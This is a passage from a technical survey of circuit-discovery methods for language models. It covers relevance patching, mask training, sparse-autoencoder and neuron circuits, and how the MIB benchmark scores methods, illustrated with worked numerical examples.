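This guarantee is limited because, although the residual stream is such a sum, later units transform it nonlinearly. Testing a circuit also ablates thousands of edges at once, so the activations no longer follow the path along which CEAP scored them. The paper gives this as the reason CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. When the prompts were resampled, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more. The two methods need the same number of passes for a given number of steps, but the paper used 200 steps for both, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five.

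### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps to a single backward pass and changes what that pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. The score of a unit $u$ is

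$$s(u) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \rho_u .$$

In practice, RelP runs an ordinary backward pass but treats some quantities as constants.

| Part of the model | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The factor by which it rescales the residual stream |
| Activation function of an MLP block | The factor by which it multiplies its input |
| Attention head | The attention weights |
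| Product of two activations | Half of the product |

As an example of the second rule, take GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, which multiplies its input $a$ by a factor between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be −1 in the clean run and 2 in the counterfactual run, so that the output rises by 2.11. The curve slopes slightly downwards at −1, so the ordinary gradient predicts a change of −0.25. RelP instead multiplies the change in input by the factor at −1, which is 0.16, and predicts +0.48, which has the right sign but is still far too low.

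Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The test measured the effects of single patches, and EAP-IG's results show that such effects are an unreliable guide to the faithfulness of a whole circuit.

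Because the attention rule treats attention weights as constants, no score can flow back to the units that determine where a head attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads determine where the name movers attend, so RelP with this rule is likely to underrate the S-inhibition heads.

EAP-IG and RelP can find very different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani used both methods to build circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both circuits. The overlap averaged 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

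### Training a mask

Attribution methods score each edge without regard to which other edges end up in the circuit. Mask methods choose all edges together. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give each edge from $j$ to $i$ a trainable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Unit $i$ then receives

$$\sum_j \left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,y'_j\right],$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the current run and $y'_j$ its output on the counterfactual prompt. At 1 the edge is intact, at 0 it is ablated, and values in between mix the two, which lets gradient descent adjust them.

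Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The target rises during training, so the circuit shrinks gradually. The numbers $z_{ji}$ are random draws from a distribution that often yields exactly 0 or 1, and training adjusts the probabilities. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 converts each number to 0 or 1. Very small circuits were hard to reach with masks on edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each unit a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

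Every training step in Edge Pruning needs forward and backward passes. The method also needs extra memory because each unit receives its own mixture of inputs, so the model must store every unit's output separately instead of keeping one running sum as its residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for CodeLlama-13B and found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,500, that matched the full model on a logic task. On IOI with 30 sentence templates in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning found circuits as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. Unlike earlier studies, this one tested circuits on prompts that had not been used to find them.

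This approach handles redundancy poorly. If a model contains two identical circuits, removing one doesn't reduce faithfulness and lowers the penalty. Training therefore tends to drop one copy, and which one it drops may be random.

The next table compares how much compute the methods need for 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. The last column matters for benchmarks that require circuits of several sizes.

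| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | For a circuit of another size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32 million | None | Search again with a new threshold |
| EAP and RelP | 2,000 | 1,000 | Reuse the scores |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6,000 | 5,000 | Reuse the scores |
| CEAP, 200 steps | 201,000 | 200,000 | Reuse the scores |
| Edge Pruning | At least one per prompt used in each training step | One per prompt used in each training step | Train again with a new target |

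### DiscoGP and sheaves

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, also train masks, but their method, DiscoGP, sets removed edges to zero instead of to their counterfactual values. The forward pass uses strict zeros and ones, while the backward pass treats the masks as continuous so that they have a gradient. DiscoGP can mask individual weights as well as edges. Its objective has three parts:

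$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first part of the loss is lower when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model. The second, the completeness term, is lower when the complement spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The third keeps the masks small. The completeness term counteracts the weakness of Edge Pruning, because a second copy of the circuit left in the complement would still solve the task and increase the loss.

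DiscoGP looks for a subgraph that contributes causally to the behaviour and can also sustain it alone, with everything else set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a sheaf. An ordinary circuit only has to work while the rest of the network supplies activations from a counterfactual prompt. Chen and colleagues use DiscoGP with edge masks only, so its results are comparable with those of ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning.

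Yu and colleagues applied a stricter test to ACDC's IOI circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit then chose the right name 51.6% of the time, which is about chance, while an edge-only DiscoGP circuit of similar size scored 100%. They concluded that patching is too lenient because the replacement activations still contain most of the original information. On IOI, the clean and counterfactual activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence.

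Neither result shows that ACDC's circuit was wrong. ACDC selected its edges under patching and DiscoGP under zero ablation, so the test matched the conditions of only one of them. A good counterfactual prompt should also produce high similarity, since it is meant to change only the information that decides the answer. A sheaf has to explain more than an ordinary circuit because it must also include units that the model needs but whose activation hardly varies between prompts. In line with this, DiscoGP kept every MLP block and more early attention heads than ACDC did.

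### From scores to a circuit

ACDC and the mask methods return a circuit directly. Attribution methods return a list of scores, so Arad and colleagues treat selecting a circuit from those scores as a separate stage of discovery. The simplest selection rules keep either every edge whose score exceeds a threshold or the $k$ highest-scoring edges (top-$k$). A threshold does not fix the circuit's size, so top-$k$ is better for comparisons at equal size.

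Both rules can use signed or absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing the most helpful edges gives a circuit that performs better but leaves out units that lower performance, such as the negative name movers. They therefore rank by absolute score.

The highest-scoring edges do not always form a connected path. Suppose a small network has two routes from input to output, one through unit A and one through unit B, and the circuit is limited to two edges. The scores in this example are invented.

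| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input to A | 7 |
| A to output | 3 |
| Input to B | 4 |
| B to output | 5 |

Top-$k$ takes the edges with scores of 7 and 5. Both are dangling, because A has no route to the output and B receives only counterfactual input, which has the same effect as ablating B. Pruning repeatedly removes dangling edges until none are left, which in this case leaves an empty circuit.

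Hanna and colleagues avoid much of this with a greedy search that starts at the output. At each step it considers only edges that lead into the circuit built so far and adds the one with the highest absolute score. In the example, it adds the edge from B to the output and then the edge from the input to B, which gives a working route with a total score of 9. But if the edge from A to the output had scored 4.5, the search would have added that edge second, and neither unit would have had any clean input. Pruning is therefore still necessary after a greedy search. In one experiment in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, circuits with a target size of 826 edges shrank to 712 for one prompt and 754 for another. Comparisons at equal size should count the edges left after pruning.

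Integer linear programming chooses all the edges at once to get the highest total score that the constraints allow. In the example, it can find the route through A, with a total of 10. One team used this method in the competition that Arad and colleagues organised. A higher total does not guarantee a more faithful circuit, because its value as a guide depends on how accurate the edge scores are.

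The same team tried two other changes. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores had an inconsistent sign, reasoning that such an edge may help on some prompts and hurt on others. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score, which gives some control over how many edges with negative scores are included.

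Most of these rules start from scores averaged over all prompts. Li and Subramani instead select the top units for each prompt and keep those that appear in at least a given share of the per-prompt circuits, usually half. A unit with a very large effect on only a few prompts can enter a circuit based on averages but not theirs.

Researchers can also combine methods. A second team in the competition averaged the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. It also used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, so that training began from a rough ranking of the edges and converged faster.

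## Finding circuits in sparse-autoencoder features and single neurons

The methods described so far usually treat an attention head or a whole MLP block as one unit. Such a unit takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so its presence in a circuit reveals little about what it does there. Researchers have also applied these methods to two smaller units: features, which a separate network learns from the model's activations, and individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The choice of unit affects how large a circuit looks and whether it recurs on other prompts.

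### Dividing an activation into features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of the model as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active on the current input. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a plural subject.

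Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The parts add up to the original activation, so writing the activation this way leaves the model's output unchanged. Features and error terms can therefore serve as units in the graph, and attribution patching works on them as it does on heads. With $\mathbf{g}$ for the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $\mathbf{x}$, the scores are

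$$s(f_i) = (f'_i - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i^\top \mathbf{g}, \qquad s(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = (\boldsymbol{\epsilon}' - \boldsymbol{\epsilon})^\top \mathbf{g},$$

where a prime marks the value on the counterfactual prompt. The bias cancels, so the scores of the features and the error add up to the score of the whole activation. The invented example below uses an activation with two dimensions and a gradient of (1, 1).

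| Part of the activation | Clean | Counterfactual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, direction (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Feature 2, direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Bias | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0 |
| Error term | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.4 |
| Whole activation | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.1, −0.1) | −2.5 |

Feature 2 accounts for most of the estimated effect, but 16% of it lies in the error term, where nobody knows what it represents.

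Marks and colleagues scored every feature and error term at each token position and kept those whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. They then selected edges similarly. A single gradient estimated most effects well but underestimated those in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps.

They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which takes the singular verb "does". Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

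A circuit that people can read may explain only a small part of the behaviour. For one type of sentence, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a relative clause, and later ones promoted the matching verb form. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

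The labels still had a practical use. Marks and colleagues took a classifier meant to recognise people's professions but which had learned to rely on gender, and ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on balanced data, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

### How the error term makes a circuit look small

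The count of 100 nodes includes error terms. A feature contributes one number at a token position, while an error term in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers. A circuit with 20 features and six error terms would therefore have 26 nodes but preserve 20 + 6 × 512 = 3,092 numbers, about twice as many as a circuit of 1,500 neurons at single positions.

The error terms may also account for much of a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of +4 and the fully ablated model 0. If the 20 features alone reach +1 and adding the six error terms raises this to +3.2, the circuit scores 80%, but the features alone score only 25%.

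Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error terms make the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without them. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. The error terms accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so a small share of the variance can evidently contain information that the model needs.

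The completeness result is less open to this objection. Ablating a few features destroyed performance even when all the error terms stayed in place, so the error terms could not do the task alone. A fair comparison of circuit sizes should include faithfulness both with and without the error terms, because a poor autoencoder leaves more of the activation in the error term, which counts as one node.

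### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Autoencoder features describe what an activation contains, but they do not simplify the step from one layer's features to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a feature back through an MLP block can therefore involve most of the block.

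A transcoder avoids this by approximating the block itself. It uses a layer of sparse features to predict the block's output from the block's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of several later MLP blocks. One feature can then represent a computation that the model spreads over many layers.

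*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and used the resulting "replacement model" to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. For each prompt, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant (*Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work). This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can calculate it without the approximation errors of attribution patching. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had used the same linearity to study the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

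The nodes of an attribution graph are active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Texas" feature receives a total input of 5. If 3 of this comes from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 1.5 from error terms, the graph leaves 30% of the input unexplained. (These numbers are invented.)

The graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer in a different way from the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Adding error terms can make the outputs match on a given prompt, but it doesn't show that the features interact as the original model's parts do. Because the method fixes the attention weights, as RelP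 does, the graph cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

Researchers therefore need to check a proposed circuit by intervening in the original model. They can change a feature's value, write the resulting change into the residual stream and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *circuit-tracer*, Anthropic's open-source library for making attribution graphs, includes feature interventions for this purpose. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing the model's steps only partially.

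### Circuits of single neurons

Finding circuits in neurons requires no autoencoder and leaves no error term. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons greatly overestimated the size of neuron circuits because they treated the wrong values as neurons.

An MLP block first turns its input into a longer list of numbers and applies a nonlinear function to each one. It then multiplies the list by a matrix, the down-projection, and adds the output to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use "neuron" for the numbers before this multiplication, while earlier studies often used the dimensions of the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 neurons in this sense and 4,096 output dimensions.

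Neurons should be the better unit because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors storing distinct information in distinct neurons. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the output dimensions, because the matrices that read from the output space could undo a rotation of it.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of output dimensions, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features on the same four types of agreement sentence that Marks and colleagues had used. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with 300 pairs of prompts, then tested them on 40 other pairs with mean ablation. Using neurons instead of output dimensions made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

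Features had their usual advantage in this comparison, since an autoencoder's error term could enter the circuit as a single node. Neuron circuits were still competitive with feature circuits in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They were also smaller than circuits of output dimensions, again by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model and substantially in the 9B model. A wider autoencoder did not noticeably reduce the size of the feature circuits.

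The result is strong evidence against the earlier estimate of 1,500 neurons, although the models also differ. It covers only one simple grammatical task. The neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, with the attention heads left running, so the 200 neurons do not fully explain how the model selects the verb.

A second experiment used 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after the researchers excluded 12 by hand. From the 257, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that earlier researchers had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model.

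To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a constant and ran the original model. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This confirms that individual neurons can have a clear role, but the 23 hand-picked neurons in the six groups are less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues consider neuron circuits still too large for a person to interpret easily.

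### Do features match the variables of a task?

A circuit can be small even if its units don't correspond to the steps of the task. Mueller and colleagues tested this correspondence more directly in the causal-variable track, a separate part of MIB. In this track, the experimenter names a variable the model might compute, then looks for the part of an activation that contains it.

One example is the carried digit in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the sum carries a 1, while 30 + 47 carries nothing. The experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the part of the activation thought to hold the carry with its value from 30 + 47. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these interventions that produce the expected answer.

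Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of dividing up an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions for each variable by training on examples of the expected answers. For plain dimensions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and autoencoder features, they trained a mask to select the relevant ones. The fifth method replaces the whole vector. The table shows the average result over layers for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets.

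| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Simple multiple choice: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
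| Science questions: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

In every row, DAS has the highest average and features score below plain dimensions. The gap is smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where features lead by one point at the best layer for three variables. One of these is the carried digit, for which all methods were at chance in that model.

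The success of DAS is less surprising than the failure of the features, because DAS trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn their units without such supervision. Plain dimensions are a fairer comparison because they went through the same mask training as the features. The benchmark used general-purpose autoencoders that other researchers had released, so better autoencoders might score higher. It also tested dimensions of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues recommend.

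A later competition produced higher scores than DAS but did not change the finding about features. No team entered a new autoencoder. Arad and colleagues report that one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions during training. In Llama 3.1, the simpler version of this method raised the average scores for continent, country and language to 84, 70 and 72, but did not improve the score for the carried digit, which was 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not use, so a higher score here may be misleading.

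### Components recur across prompts, neurons across few

Circuits for a task should contain roughly the same units on different prompts and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties for circuits made of MLP neurons and for circuits made of larger components (attention heads and MLP blocks).

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For each model and task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and 200 others to measure the effects of ablation.

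Let $C_i$ be the top 10% of units for prompt $i$, and let $S$ be the task circuit, which contains every unit that appears in at least half of the $n$ per-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Two further measures use ablation. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the task circuit than from ablating a random set of similar units, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average lost from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

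| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur. This contrast holds for both attribution methods and both types of ablation.

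Much of the component overlap in the Gemma models follows from how few MLP blocks they have. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is 24 units. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads make up between half and three quarters of these circuits, so their overlap is not forced in the same way.

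Some of the overlap between circuits may be real. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. These shared components may do general work that every task needs, in which case the low specificity reflects the model rather than a flaw in the method. Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to only one of two tasks. This usually did no more damage to that task than to others. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components specific to it were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

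Even with low reuse, many neurons are shared. The top 10% of a model's neurons contains about 23,000 to 35,000, so even 3.9% of them is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, several times the size of the circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Low reuse and small circuits can both occur if a small set of neurons accounts for much of the behaviour on every prompt while most of the top 10% varies between prompts.

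The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the Jaccard index between EAP-IG and RelP circuits was 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The two methods' component scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Even in the Llama models, where the scores agreed best, the component circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. High reuse within one method is therefore not evidence that another method would select the same units.

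### Features in Gemma 2 2B

Li and Subramani tested whether features combine the recurrence of components with the specificity of neurons. They used Gemma 2 2B and published autoencoders for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. With EAP-IG, features behaved much like neurons.

| Measure | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
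| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference in reuse between neurons and features comes from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Without addition, the averages are about 10% and 13%. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave similar reuse on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

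Feature circuits looked much smaller than neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, with similar necessity. However, the selection rule favoured smaller feature circuits. The researchers selected the top 10% of all neurons in the model, which gave about 24,000 neurons, but selected the top 10% of only those features whose activation differed between the clean and counterfactual prompts, which gave about 1,100 to 3,100 features. The feature list for a single prompt was therefore 8 to 22 times shorter than the neuron list before the researchers looked for recurring units.

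The count also leaves out the error terms, which Li and Subramani held at their clean-prompt values during every ablation. The share of variance the features left unexplained ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. With 2,304 dimensions in each of 26 layers, the error terms contained almost 60,000 numbers per token. Holding these numbers fixed may also have limited the damage from ablating features.

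On IOI, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%, so recurring features need not be important. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 160,000, which shows that the error terms could not do the task alone. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

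## Scoring methods on a shared benchmark

Most of the studies described so far used their own prompts, counterfactuals and circuit sizes, so their scores are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to standardize these choices. Its circuit track tests all methods on the same tasks and models, and the final scores come from prompts that the methods' developers never see.

### Tasks, models and hidden prompts

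The circuit track covers eleven combinations of a task and a model.

| Task | Example | Models | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| Colour questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered answers | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 50 |
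| Easy science questions | School questions with four lettered answers | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,188 |
| Hard science questions | The same format | Llama-3.1 8B | 586 |

Mueller and colleagues left out combinations of model and task where the model performs badly. For example, GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI sentences right but only 6% of the colour questions. They also left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because these models split numbers into single digits.

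Each task has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning, and a public and a private test set. For IOI, these four sets share no sentence templates, names, places or objects. A good score on the private test set therefore shows that the circuits still work on sentences built from new material, but not that the method would find the same circuits from another training sample.

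Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual. For IOI, the circuit track uses the counterfactual that repeats the other name, so finding the previous token heads adds almost nothing to a method's score.

### Two scores from the faithfulness curve

The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness, $f(C)$, on a scale where the fully ablated network scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is larger in the circuit than in the full model. This happens if the circuit leaves out units that reduce the difference, such as the negative name mover heads. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of +4 and the ablated network −4. A circuit that reaches +12 is 16 above the ablated network, compared with 8 for the full model, so its faithfulness is 16/8 = 2. This circuit is a poor description of the model's behaviour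 because it does the task better than the model does.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, for better or worse. They therefore defined two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

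$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a proportion $k$ of the network's edges. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0.

Two invented methods illustrate how the scores can disagree. Method A favours edges that help with the task, while method B is designed to match the full model.

| Share of edges in the circuit | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
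|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The benchmark also uses the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. For example, the interval from 10% to 50% adds 0.4 × (1.2 + 1.6)/2 = 0.56 to method A's CPR. The distances from 1 at those two sizes are 0.2 and 0.6, so the same interval adds 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.16 to its CMD.

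| Interval | CPR, method A | CPR, method B | CMD, method A | CMD, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Total | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Method A has the better CPR and method B has the better CMD. Yet when both circuits contain only 1% of the edges, method A's is much closer to the full model. This difference hardly affects the CMD because the interval from 1% to 10% is so narrow.

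### Very small circuits barely count

The benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. These sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which Mueller and colleagues also use to plot the faithfulness curve. But they integrate over $k$ itself, so the area is measured on a linear scale. The trapezoidal rule gives the sizes the following weights, shown with the weights for a logarithmic scale for comparison.

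| Circuit sizes | Weight on the linear scale | Weight on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% | 1.4% | 38% |
| 2%, 5% and 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 20% and 50% | 60% | 23% |
| 100% | 25% | 5% |

The scores of random circuits confirm that the scale is linear. A circuit of random edges should recover almost nothing until it contains the whole network, so its CMD should be 0.75 on a linear scale and about 0.95 on a logarithmic one. The random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.75.

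Two methods can therefore have the same CMD even though only one of them finds good small circuits. For example, CMD is 0.03 for a method whose circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.96 at every size below 100%. It also rounds to 0.03 for a method whose circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. In GPT-2 small, 2% of the edges is about 650, far more than the 68 edges that ACDC kept for completing a sentence with a later year. The circuits that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B contain 0.04% of the edges, a smaller share than any on the benchmark.

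The full network also adds 0.25 to every CPR, since its faithfulness is always 1. A method whose smaller circuits recover nothing still gets a CPR of 0.25.

### One method, two sets of circuits

For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores cannot describe the same circuits. CPR is the area under the curve, so a CPR of 1.85 means the curve is on average 0.85 above 1. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so for the same circuits it must be at least 0.85.

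Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The CPR circuits therefore favour edges that help with the task, while the CMD circuits include edges with strong effects, whether they help or hurt. CPR and CMD both evaluate the same list of edge scores, but a method that does well on both has not found a single circuit that does so.

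For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG have the same CMD, 0.03, but EAP's CPR is only 1.20. Both methods rank edges well enough by size of effect, and they differ only when the sign matters. The gap is larger in Qwen-2.5, where EAP has a CPR of 0.26, almost exactly what it would get if its smaller circuits recovered nothing. Its CMD there is 0.15, much better than random. An edge whose score has the wrong sign can still enter a circuit chosen by absolute score, so inaccurate signs would explain both results.

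### The 2025 competition

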